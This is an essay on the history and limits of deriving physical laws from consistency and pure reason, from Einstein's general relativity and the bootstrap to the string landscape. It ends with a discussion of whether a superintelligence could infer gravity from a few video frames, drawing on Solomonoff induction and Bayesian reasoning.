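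Einstein opened the lecture by advising his audience to ignore what physicists say about their methods and watch what they do. Historians have followed this advice with his notebooks. In 1954 he wrote that the equations of general relativity could be found only by a purely formal principle. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as history and attribute them partly to "selective amnesia". In their account, Einstein kept the physical framework of the Entwurf theory in 1915 and changed his definition of the gravitational field, which led him back to the tensor he had rejected. They admit that no conclusive evidence shows whether the physics or the mathematics came first, but argue that he needed both. They also think his tidier version served to justify his later search for a unified theory.

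The mathematician David Hilbert came closer to trying the purely mathematical approach. After hearing Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory, he presented his own equations on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's final paper. But page proofs found in the 1990s show that Hilbert was still restricting the coordinates, because he had accepted Einstein's mistaken argument that this was necessary. He removed the restriction before publication.

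### Why these theories succeeded

Well-tested premises cannot fully explain why Einstein and Dirac succeeded, because Eddington also started from relativity and quantum theory. He tried to derive numbers that those theories do not determine. Einstein and Dirac sought only the form of a law, and took the values of c, G, and the electron's charge and mass from experiment.

Einstein and Dirac also required their equations to agree with older theories wherever those had worked. General relativity had to reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, so it had to fit two centuries of planetary observations. Descartes never required his vortex theory to reproduce Kepler's laws, and his followers failed when they tried to make it do so.

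Even so, most theories of this kind failed. The Entwurf theory, Nordström's theory and the Klein-Gordon equation for the electron all came from able physicists reasoning carefully from good principles, and observation contradicted all three. People who cite general relativity as a triumph of pure thought are leaving out the similar theories that failed.

Talent does not explain the difference either, since the same physicists had both successes and failures. Einstein worked on unified theories for his last three decades without a comparable success. Dirac's 1928 equation combined two theories that experimenters had tested in detail, but he had only a rough match between three large numbers to work from in 1937.

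## Unified theories and the constants they did not predict

Einstein and Dirac left the constants in their equations for experimenters to measure. The physicists who built the Standard Model in the 1960s and 1970s had to do the same. Their theory agrees with almost every measurement at particle accelerators, but only after physicists put about 19 measured numbers into it.

| Kind of constant | Number | What they describe |
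|---|---|---|
| Quark masses | 6 | The top quark is about 80,000 times as heavy as the up quark |
| Masses of the electron, muon and tau | 3 | The tau is about 3,500 times as heavy as the electron |
| Strengths of forces | 3 | One for the strong force, two for electromagnetism and the weak force together |
| Higgs field | 2 | The mass of the Higgs boson, and the strength of the field that gives other particles mass |
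| Quark mixing | 4 | How readily one type of quark turns into another |
| Strong-force angle | 1 | How differently the strong force treats matter and antimatter (less than about 10⁻¹⁰) |

*The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) gives the same total and adds seven constants for the masses and mixing of neutrinos. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) lists 18, without the strong-force angle, and adds nine for neutrinos. *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* counts 31, including those from cosmology.

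Many physicists have hoped for a deeper theory with nothing left to measure. Gross (1992), in *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD*, quotes Einstein's belief that the laws of nature contain only "rationally, completely determined constants". *Aspects of Twistor Geometry and Supersymmetric Field Theories within Superstring Theory* suggests that if just one theory were consistent with everything we already know, physicists could take a "purely rationalistic point of view" and eliminate rival theories by proving them inconsistent instead of testing them. This hope, which the work calls extraordinarily optimistic, still relies on what experiments have already shown.

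### Einstein's unified field theories

In the 1920s Einstein set out to derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single theory. *Hilbert's 'World Equations' and His Vision of a Unified Science* lists three routes that theorists tried: changing the field equations, changing the geometry of spacetime, and adding dimensions. Theodor Kaluza had added a fifth dimension in 1921, which gave the metric 15 independent entries instead of ten. Ten of them can describe gravity and four can describe electromagnetism, which leaves one over.

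Einstein wanted particles to emerge from the equations as smooth, stable concentrations of the field. If only certain concentrations were possible, the theory would determine the electron's mass and charge. In a manuscript of the late 1930s he called his five-dimensional theory "completely satisfactory from a formal point of view". But in 1943 he and Wolfgang Pauli proved that equations of this kind have no solutions that are both unchanging in time and smooth everywhere. According to *Einstein's Washington Manuscript on Unified Field Theory* (2020), this proof ended his work on extra dimensions.

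Einstein kept trying other geometries until he died in 1955. In *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), the physicist Lee Smolin blames the failure on Einstein's trust in mathematical beauty. Einstein also began without knowing about the strong and weak forces, which physicists identified in the 1930s, while he was trying to unify the other two. He could not have deduced their existence from the geometry of gravity and electromagnetism.

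### The bootstrap

By the early 1960s physicists were discovering new strongly interacting particles at accelerators every few months, and theorists could not calculate how the particles behaved. Geoffrey Chew, a physicist at Berkeley, proposed that none of these particles is more elementary than the others, and that each is a combination of the rest.

Chew worked with the S-matrix, a table from which physicists can calculate the probability of every outcome of a collision. The probabilities must add up to 1, no effect may come before its cause, and special relativity must hold. The bootstrap conjecture was that only one S-matrix satisfies all these general principles, so that consistency alone would fix the particles' masses and the forces between them.

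van Leeuwen (2024), in *From S-matrix theory to strings*, describes a typical calculation. Two pions attract each other by exchanging a particle called the rho meson. The attraction can bind the pions briefly into a new particle, which is itself a rho meson. The mass and interaction strength of the rho that comes out must therefore equal those of the rho that went in, and this gives two equations for two unknowns.

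In practice, physicists put in the measured values and checked that similar ones came out. They also ignored most of the other particles that could take part. Chew had to add conserved quantities such as strangeness by hand and could not see how to get electrons or light from his principles.

Chew's principles were sound, but the conjecture that they permit only one possible world turned out to be false. In 1973 theorists found a successful theory of the strong force, quantum chromodynamics, in which quarks carry one of three "colours". Gross points out that infinitely many theories of this type satisfy all of Chew's principles. With three colours, for example, the theory behaves well at high energies for any number of quark types up to 16, and there are six in nature. Theories with four or five colours also work.

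### SU(5) and the life of the proton

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force, with a symmetry called SU(5). This was a more modest attempt, aimed mainly at the three force strengths. If the forces merge at some very high energy, the three strengths we measure depend on only two unknowns, the strength of the single force and the energy at which it splits. Physicists can therefore work out both unknowns from two of the measured strengths and predict the third.

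Physicists usually state the prediction as a value of sin²θ, where θ is the weak mixing angle. The value of sin²θ is the weak force's share of the inverse fine-structure constant, about 30/128 at the W boson's energy. SU(5) makes it exactly 3/8 at the energy where the forces merge. It falls at lower energies because the forces' strengths diverge at rates that depend on which particles exist. Georgi and Glashow's simplest version of the theory has no new particles across about 12 powers of ten in energy.

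SU(5) predicted a value of 0.214 for the weak mixing parameter sin²θ_W, with an uncertainty of about 0.004. *The Status of the Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model and Beyond* quotes early measurements of 0.215 ± 0.014 and 0.216 ± 0.020, which seemed to confirm the prediction. Better data then raised the measured value to 0.228 ± 0.0044, and it is now about 0.231. The prediction was 7 per cent too low, which is far closer than chance would suggest but well outside the error.

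SU(5) also implied that the ratio of the strange quark's mass to the down quark's equals the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's, but the actual ratios are about 20 and 207.

The theory's most dramatic prediction was that protons decay. SU(5) puts quarks and electrons in the same families, so very heavy new particles can turn one into the other, and a proton can decay into a positron and a pion. The proton's lifetime is roughly M⁴/(α²m⁵) in suitable units, where M is the mass of the new particles, α is the strength of the single force, and m is the proton's mass. The simplest calculation puts M at about 7 × 10¹⁴ GeV (billion electronvolts) and α at about 1/41, which gives a lifetime of around 10³¹ years.

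Physicists can look for proton decay without waiting out a proton's lifetime, because they can watch many protons at once. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors 27,200 tonnes of water, which contain about 9 × 10³³ protons. If the proton's lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 900 of them would decay every year.

An American detector showed that the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion exceeds 6 × 10³¹ years, which seemed to rule out the simplest SU(5) theory. *Search for proton decay via p→e⁺π⁰ and p→μ⁺π⁰* (2020) reports that Super-Kamiokande later raised this limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) found no sign of decay into a positron and an invisible particle either.

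Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, changes how quickly the strengths of the forces vary with energy. *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009) notes that theorists used it in 1981 to predict a sin²θ of 0.23, ten years before precise measurements confirmed it. This was a real success, since the data of 1981 favoured 0.21. But the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has found none of the partners, and the supersymmetric version of the Standard Model adds many constants that it does not predict. *Quantum Field Theory and the Electroweak Standard Model* (2018) counts more than a hundred free parameters in it.

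These unknowns also make the theory hard to refute. *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* argues that Super-Kamiokande had excluded the theory's simplest form because the experiment did not observe the predicted proton decays into kaons. *Proton decay and grand unification*, however, calls the same theory "perfectly viable".

### String theory's many solutions

String theory grew out of the bootstrap. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for collisions that satisfied many of Chew's principles, and other physicists realised that it describes vibrating strings. Van Leeuwen shows that theorists could determine all but one of the parameters in these early models by reasoning, and this drew them away from experimental data. This happened before the mid-1970s, when they reinterpreted the strings as a theory of gravity and all the other forces, at energies no accelerator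 can reach.

In 1984, Michael Green and John Schwarz removed a serious inconsistency from string theory, and hopes for it rose sharply. *What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?* (2018) recalls the expectation that mathematical consistency would uniquely determine the particles, their masses and the strengths of the forces.

String theory has no dimensionless constant to adjust, but it needs six or seven extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see. Their size and shape determine which particles and constants we observe. *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory* recounts how theorists first hoped for a single string theory, then counted five, then found that all five belong to one theory with a continuous range of solutions. None of those solutions can describe our world, because they all have no cosmological constant and exact supersymmetry, which would give every particle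 the same mass as its partner.

More realistic solutions involve fluxes, fields that thread the extra dimensions in whole-number amounts. If seven extra dimensions form the simplest possible shape, a flux can wrap around any three of them, which gives (7 × 6 × 5)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 35 independent fluxes. More complicated shapes allow hundreds. Each choice of whole numbers can produce a different vacuum, a stable or long-lived state of empty space with its own particles and constants. With 500 fluxes, each able to take ten values, the number of combinations would be 10⁵⁰⁰, the figure physicists quote most often. *The Duel* reports earlier estimates of 10¹⁰⁰ or 10²⁰⁰.

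Mathematicians have since proved that certain classes of these vacua are finite in number, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026). A finite number can still be far too large to be useful. *Bounding field excursions along null geodesics with applications to cosmology* (2025) estimates that about 10¹⁵⁰ vacua would be enough to expect one with a cosmological constant and a Higgs mass as small as ours. The other measured constants have perhaps 100 significant digits in total. If 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10²⁵⁰ of them would match all the measurements so far and still differ from one another in the next digit.

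### Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant

Steven Weinberg, one of the founders of the Standard Model, made the best-known use of such variety in 1987, before the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Simple estimates from quantum theory gave a cosmological constant about 10¹²⁰ times too large to fit observations. Weinberg asked how large the constant could be and still allow observers to exist, much as Dicke had asked about the age of the universe.

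1. Matter thins out as the universe expands, but the energy density due to a cosmological constant stays the same.
2. Once that energy greatly exceeds the energy of matter, it drives everything apart too fast for new galaxies to form.
3. Astronomers had seen quasars, and therefore galaxies, at redshifts above 4. Distances were then less than a fifth of what they are today, so matter was more than 125 times as dense.
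4. A constant with an energy density up to a few hundred times that of matter today would still have allowed those galaxies to form, but a much larger one would not.

The energy behind the accelerating expansion turned out to have about 2.2 times the present density of matter. Weinberg's limit was about 200 times higher than the measured value, which is a poor prediction by ordinary standards but much better than an error of a factor of 10¹²⁰.

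Weinberg's upper limit on the cosmological constant needs only one assumption beyond ordinary cosmology, that observers need galaxies. To explain why the constant is small, he needed three more: the constant takes different values in different regions or universes, a range of small values is about as common as an equally wide range of larger ones, and everything else stays the same. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if the ripples in the early universe that grew into galaxies had been ten times stronger, galaxies could have formed with a constant 1,000 times larger. Nobody has observed another region with a different value, so the explanation depends on three assumptions that astronomers cannot check.

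### A Higgs mass predicted three years early

In *Asymptotic safety of gravity and the Higgs boson mass* (2009), Shaposhnikov and Wetterich predicted a Higgs boson mass of 126 GeV, with an uncertainty of a few GeV. Experiments at the LHC detected the particle in 2012, with a mass of about 125 GeV.

Some physicists assumed that gravity is asymptotically safe, which means that its effective strength levels off at extremely high energies instead of growing without limit. They also assumed that no new particles affect the calculation between the energies of the LHC and those at which gravity becomes strong. The Higgs boson's mass depends on how strongly it interacts with itself. If gravity forces the strength of this interaction to almost zero at the highest energies, the top quark drives it back up at lower ones, and physicists can calculate the value it reaches there.

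The prediction also required choosing the signs of three gravitational effects. Gravity had to weaken the Higgs boson's self-interaction towards low energies, but weaken the other forces and the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field towards high energies. Existing calculations supported the sign chosen for the self-interaction; the opposite sign would have allowed any Higgs mass from 126 to 174 GeV. Calculations disagreed about the sign for the top quark, and Shaposhnikov and Wetterich chose the one that allows the quark to have mass.

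They used two physical assumptions, three signs and several measured constants to get one new number. The result is very sensitive to the mass of the top quark. In their formula, raising the top quark mass by 2.1 GeV raises the predicted Higgs mass by 4.1 GeV. They used 171.3 GeV for the top quark, but later measurements gave about 172.6 GeV, which moves the prediction to about 129 GeV. *Higgs boson mass and new physics* (2012) obtained about 128 GeV with a more careful calculation, and Kwapisz (2019), in *Asymptotic safety, the Higgs mass and beyond the Standard Model physics*, gives 130 GeV. Kwapisz could recover the observed mass by adding an undiscovered particle, but physicists had already measured the Higgs mass by then.

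The Higgs mass prediction is better evidence than Eddington had, because it came before the measurement. But in 2009, experiments allowed a Higgs mass between roughly 115 and 185 GeV, so a random guess would have come within 3 GeV of the right value about one time in twelve. Physicists had published dozens of other predictions, so a few were bound to succeed.

### Accidents, missing theories and non-empirical arguments

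Susskind and others conclude that most constants are environmental accidents. On their view, the fine-structure constant (about 1/137) is like the Earth's distance from the Sun. Its value varies from place to place, and we find one that allows life because we could not live anywhere else. Kepler had earlier mistaken an accident for a law when he tried to explain the number of planets.

The Dutch physicist Bert Schellekens had defended this view in a 1998 lecture, which he later translated as *The Landscape "avant la lettre"* (2006). He argued that a unique answer would itself be puzzling, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the only constants mathematics allows were also suitable for life.

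Other physicists think the right theory is still missing. In *Reflections and Impressionistic Portrait* (2012), the theorist Mikhail Shifman calls the landscape an idea "born out of desperation" after the search for a unique vacuum had failed. He suggests that physicists may not have enough data yet. Gross, writing about the bootstrap, likewise thought that the hope for uniqueness had to wait for "a higher level of unification". Newton lacked the theory needed to calculate the colour of gold, but nobody took this as evidence that the colour was an accident.

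The philosopher Richard Dawid defended string theory in a 2013 book by arguing that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before any experiment tests it. His three arguments are that physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none, that string theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and that earlier theories with these advantages, such as the Standard Model, later passed their tests. He also stressed that string theory has no free parameters.

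The bootstrap is a difficult case for Dawid. In the 1960s many able physicists thought it had no serious rival because quantum field theory seemed unable to describe the strong force. Lev Landau had declared one standard version of field theory dead. Within a few years a field theory had displaced the bootstrap, so the failure to find an alternative had been weak evidence that none existed. Dawid's argument from earlier successes also depends on which theories we count, and physicists had a great deal of data to guide them while they were building the Standard Model.

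Critics object that these arguments give up testing. *String Theory: From Physics to Metaphysics* warns that the landscape combined with anthropic selection could make the theory impossible to refute, since any measured constant that permits life will match some vacuum. Van Leeuwen thinks the disagreement involves more than a shortage of data, because everyone working on quantum gravity has to judge theories without decisive experiments. String theorists and their critics also disagree about which theoretical results count as evidence.

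Dawid is right that physicists need some way to decide which untested theories to work on. A lack of alternatives is a reasonable guide for that, but a much weaker reason to believe that a theory is true.

### Consistency constraints in 2025 and 2026

Physicists now often use consistency to rule theories out instead of trying to identify a single correct one. In the swampland programme, they look for theories that seem acceptable on their own but cannot be combined with quantum gravity. *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) explains that the criteria for identifying such theories usually start as conjectures, which theorists then test against known string solutions and general arguments about gravity.

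Some of these conjectures imply that dark energy, the cause of the accelerating expansion, cannot stay constant for ever. Recent data give this some support. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) reports that data from the DESI survey, combined with measurements of radiation from the early universe, favour changing dark energy over a constant at 3.1 standard errors. Its density may have fallen by about 10 per cent over the last several billion years. Adding one set of supernova data had raised the preference to 4.2 standard errors, but recalibrating the supernova data reduced it to just over 3. Anchordoqui and Lüst do not consider the evidence conclusive.

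Even a firm discovery that dark energy changes would not be strong evidence for string theory, because theories without strings also allow it to change. If dark energy proves constant, string theorists can drop the conjecture that rules this out without giving up string theory.

*Evolving Dark Sector and the Dark Dimension Scenario* (2025) uses swampland conjectures and the measured amount of dark energy to make a riskier prediction, that there is one extra dimension about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. At distances well below that size, gravity would follow an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square one. Laboratory experiments have confirmed the inverse-square law down to about 50 microns, so they are not far from being able to test the prediction.

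Modern bootstrap researchers have also lowered their aims. *Snowmass White Paper* (2022) calls the old idea "far too optimistic", and *Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) describes a search for special corners in the space of possible theories. However, two recent results come close to achieving Chew's goal for one formula.

Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, added two assumptions to the usual principles: that the probability of a collision falls off extremely fast at high energy, and that the formula is zero only where consistency forces it to be. They proved that Veneziano's formula and its counterpart for gravity are then the only possibilities, in an approximation that leaves out some quantum corrections. They admit that additional zeros would be consistent, so their second assumption is a preference for simplicity.

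Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, replaced that preference with the largest possible amount of supersymmetry and a few technical conditions. For forces like the strong force, Veneziano's formula was again the only solution. For gravity, a second solution with infinitely many kinds of particle at a single mass also met the conditions, and they needed a further assumption to exclude it. Our world does not have that much supersymmetry. The proofs also concern how strings scatter, and neither determines the shape of the extra dimensions, on which the Standard Model's constants would depend.

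## Whether these failures limit a superintelligent reasoner

Nobody has yet singled out a theory of our world by consistency alone. But everyone who has tried was human, and a much better reasoner might succeed. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* illustrates this possibility with a story about a civilisation in which people as intelligent as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and over about six weeks people record 4,194,304 bits. After ten years of thought, their two leading theories are that the pattern shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules.

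Yudkowsky then claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence would have invented general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

### Three readings of the claim

People who argue about this passage may have any of three claims in mind:

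- General relativity is on the reasoner's list of possible theories.
- The reasoner judges general relativity to be probable.
- The reasoner knows the theory well enough to build things that depend on it.

It is easy to list a theory. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them. A reasoner that considers every computable theory has general relativity on its list before it sees an apple. Yudkowsky's phrase "direct consideration" suggests the stronger claim that the reasoner gives the theory a serious share of its attention.

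Building things takes much more than the right equations. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mainly because gravity is weaker at their altitude. If engineers ignored this, position errors could grow by about 11 kilometres a day. To calculate the correction, they also need the speed of light and the strength of the Earth's gravity.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal's reason for reading it this way is that a hypothesis matters only if the reasoner can use it to achieve something.

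### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for a perfect reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It works as follows:

1. Write all observations as a string of bits.
2. Count every computer program that makes predictions about such strings as a hypothesis.
3. Give each hypothesis a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down therefore starts out about 1,000 times less probable.
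4. As each new bit arrives, update all the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Predict the next bit by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on this method's prediction errors. If the world is deterministic and its shortest program has K bits, the probabilities that the method assigns to the wrong next bit at each step add up to at most K ln 2. For a world that takes 8,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 5,545, even if the observations never end.

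The guarantee does not limit when the errors occur, so the method could do badly on the first few thousand bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats Solomonoff's version of the bound as a justification for using the method to predict long sequences of low complexity. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists predicting short sequences among the theory's weak points.

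Three frames of uncompressed webcam video hold about 22 million bits, so they are not short in that sense. But the guarantee applies to predicting pixels, and a reasoner can predict nearly all the pixels in a video of an apple without the right theory of gravity.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. To find the shortest program that produces a given string, we would need to know which of the shorter programs eventually produce it and which run for ever without doing so. Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general method can determine this. A computer can approach the ideal probabilities from below by running more programs for longer, but we can't compute how close it has come.

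The ideal also depends on the choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a long row of zeros. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that fits the row prints zeros for ever, so the method predicts another zero. In a contrived language, the shortest program might switch to ones after the tenth digit. The usual reply is that reasoners who start with different languages come to agree as data accumulate. But Neth points out that computable approximations to the ideal do not always converge in this way, so the reply may not apply to a machine that could actually exist.

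This problem is worst when data are scarce. If a translator from one language to another takes 100 bits, changing languages can lower a theory's prior by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Real systems also make errors that the ideal would not. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor that falls short of the ideal by a small amount, about η bits, when averaged over all worlds according to their priors. In a single world whose shortest program has K bits, its extra error can be as large as roughly η × 2ᴷ. If η is a thousandth of a bit, this is about 1,000 for a 20-bit world and about a billion for a 40-bit one. A predictor can therefore do very well on average but very badly in a complicated world to which it gave little weight. This is a reason for caution about a machine that has to work out unfamiliar physics.

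### When two theories predict the same data

Even a perfect reasoner faces a limit, which follows from Bayes' rule. For Newton's theory N, general relativity R and data D, the rule is

P(N|D)/P(R|D) = [P(D|N)/P(D|R)] × [P(N)/P(R)].

The left side gives the odds after seeing the data. The last factor is the prior odds, and the factor before it compares how strongly each theory predicted the data. If both theories predicted the data equally well, that factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

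The apple is very nearly such a case. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts from rest in the first frame. By the third frame it has fallen about 2.2 centimetres. Newton's theory and general relativity disagree about this distance by less than one part in a billion, so their predictions differ by less than the width of an atom, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. If Newton's theory starts as the favourite at 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after three frames, and after three million frames of the same kind.

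Suppose astronomers measure the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit as 43 seconds of arc per century, with a standard error of 5. General relativity predicts 43 and Newton's theory predicts none. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this one measurement multiplies the odds of relativity over Newton's theory by about 10¹⁶. An unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the Sun could also have caused the turning, so astronomers had to look for those too.

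More thought can change the odds between theories only by showing that one of them makes a different prediction from the one the reasoner had assumed, as Einstein found when he calculated Mercury's orbit. If the theories really do make the same predictions, more thought cannot change the odds between them.

Yudkowsky accepts this limit. He writes that a bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. His story also fits the limit. Ten years of thought did not settle whether the stars were showing a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, but the first 128 bits of a second message did. A third message required a major change in the theory of how the objects moved. The limit does not contradict his claim that people could get by with far less data than most of us imagine.

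### How many bits a constant takes

A reasoner needs about 33 bits of information to know the fine-structure constant to ten digits, because there are ten billion possible strings of ten digits and log₂(10¹⁰) is about 33.2. Without any evidence, a reasoner that considers all these strings equally likely has one chance in ten billion of guessing the right one. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky similarly calculates that it takes about 27 bits to pick one theory out of 100 million.

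The prior would be higher if the fine-structure constant had a short formula. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* compares a thousand 9s in a row, which a very short program can print, with a thousand random digits, which have no description shorter than the digits themselves. A 20-bit formula for the constant would have a prior of about one in a million instead of one in ten billion, but Carroll's argument makes such a formula unlikely.

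Thirty-three bits is very little. All the measured constants of particle physics together have perhaps 100 significant digits, or about 332 bits, while a single webcam frame has more than 7 million bits. The video has plenty of bits, but hardly any of them depend on the constants.

The apple's colour, for example, depends on the fine-structure constant, which affects the wavelengths that the apple's pigments absorb. It also depends on the pigments themselves, the lamp and the camera's three colour filters. A slightly different constant with a slightly different lamp would produce exactly the same pixels, so no amount of thought could recover the constant's tenth digit from them. An engineer may need only three digits, which take 10 bits, but even those have to come from data that depend on the constant and little else.

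### Two apples and a webcam

titotal's main argument is that a webcam cannot show masses attracting each other. Suppose two apples, each with a mass of 0.1 kilograms, are half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them as

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

titotal gets about the right force but uses the same number for the acceleration. Dividing the force by the mass gives an acceleration more than ten times as large, which changes the other results too.

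| Quantity | titotal | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide in empty space | 5 days | 1.2 days |

The mistake doesn't affect titotal's conclusion. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is still about a million times too small for a webcam to detect. Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is 7 billion times the attraction between the two apples. When Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, he used heavy lead balls and a delicate torsion balance, and shielded the apparatus from draughts.

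A video of two falling apples might seem to contradict Newton's theory of gravity, since the apples move in parallel and not towards each other. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple. titotal thinks other explanations would look simpler, such as the ground pulling on everything with a constant force or the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship.

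The spaceship example somewhat undercuts titotal's argument, because a reasoner who took it seriously would start from the principle of equivalence, as Einstein did. But Nordström started from much the same place, and no one could use a webcam to distinguish his theory from Einstein's.

titotal also played a trick on readers. The post invites them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who had deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

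### Whether relativity is the simpler theory

When the data fit two theories equally well, the choice between them depends on their priors. Several readers challenged titotal's assumption that Newton's theory is simpler. Einstein's equation can be written in a few symbols if the mathematics of curved space is already familiar. Newton's theory looks short partly because we take flat space for granted and do not count the symbols needed to describe it.

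titotal replied that the equation becomes long and ugly once someone writes out all its terms, and that a programmer simulating an apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. One reader objected that this confuses a short theory with a fast program. Solomonoff induction penalises long programs but not slow ones, so the time it takes to solve Einstein's equation doesn't matter.

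The objection is right about speed but only partly right about length. In Solomonoff induction a hypothesis is a program that outputs predictions, so an equation has to come with instructions for solving it. Those instructions might be short, and other laws could share them, but they still add to the program's length. titotal later granted that general relativity might be the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the behaviour of light, but a reasoner with three frames doesn't know these things.

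The best reply to titotal is that a solid apple is itself evidence for something like quantum mechanics, if the reasoner can work out that apples consist of charged particles. In nineteenth-century physics, the apple's atoms would collapse, because an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards in about 10 trillionths of a second. Combining quantum mechanics with special relativity then leaves few possible theories of gravity, and general relativity is one of them.

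This argument makes it more plausible that a superintelligence would think of general relativity early. But it can't replace measurement, since physicists still needed to observe the bending of light to rule out a theory like Nordström's. The apple also looks the same in a simulation that has no atoms. Readers answered that a realistic simulation is more complicated than the physics it imitates, and that whoever made it probably copied apples from a world that had them. The apple would then be a faint clue about the programmer's world.

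Another reader pointed out that a hypothesis about the video has to describe the laws and also the scene: a camera, a lamp, an apple, and where they all are. The laws might fit in a kilobyte, but the scene could take far more. A reasoner that penalises every bit equally might accept a strange law of gravity if it made the description of the scene slightly shorter.

### The argument from history

The failures of rationalist physics suggest an argument against Yudkowsky's view that doesn't depend on webcams:

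1. Very able people tried to derive physics from little observation.
2. They failed.
3. They failed because they lacked data.
4. A superintelligence would lack the data too.

If all four premises are true, we should expect a superintelligence to fail as well.

Able people, including Descartes, Kant, Eddington and Einstein, tried and failed, but they were few, and a superintelligence would by definition be more able than any of them. The record of failure is also incomplete evidence about what is possible, because people choose which problems to attempt. Hegel's attempt to derive the distances of the planets was hopeless, and a good reasoner would have recognised this and worked on something else.

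Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to these failures is Einstein. *Einstein's Speed* argues that Einstein was "still data-driven" because he studied the known laws of physics, learned what they had in common, and used this to predict the form of a new one. This describes well how principles can carry information from one part of physics to another. But Yudkowsky overstates this when he says that Einstein reasoned for years without making any mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct. Mercury's orbit was one of Einstein's reasons for giving up his 1913 equations.

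Einstein's confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence just to pick the right equations out of so many possible ones. The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein may have been lucky.

We can roughly estimate how much luck could have helped. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that singling out general relativity takes 29.3 bits. If a thousand theorists had each backed a different theory at random, their guesses together would have supplied about 10 of those bits. The chance that any of them was right would still have been only about one in 650,000. Luck on that scale can't explain Einstein's success, but it does mean we should judge his method by the results of everyone who used it, including Einstein himself after 1915.

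The premise that the failures came from a lack of data is the weakest of the four. Many of them were at least partly failures of reasoning:

| Attempt | What went wrong | What better reasoning alone could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes' collision rules | The rules contradict each other | Exposed the contradiction, but not shown which quantities nature conserves |
| Kant's geometry | He took one consistent geometry for the only possible one | Kept the others open, but not measured the curvature of space |
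| Eddington's 137 | He changed the derivation to follow the measurements | Recognised that the derivation was weak, but not supplied the missing digits |
| Einstein's 1913 theory of gravity | He misunderstood the role of coordinates | Reached the right equations about two years earlier |
| Einstein's unified theories | He started without two of the four forces | Probably very little |
| Bondi's steady-state universe | A consistent principle turned out to be false | Treated the principle as one possibility among several |

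Of these failures, Einstein's mistake about coordinates best supports Yudkowsky's view, because the observations needed to correct it were already in print. By 1886 Riemann's geometry and Maxwell's equations had been public for decades, physicists had measured how flowing water drags light, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned faster than Newton's theory predicted. A much better reasoner might have found general relativity then, almost thirty years before Einstein. That would have been extraordinary, but it would have relied on two centuries of astronomy rather than the three frames of video Yudkowsky describes.

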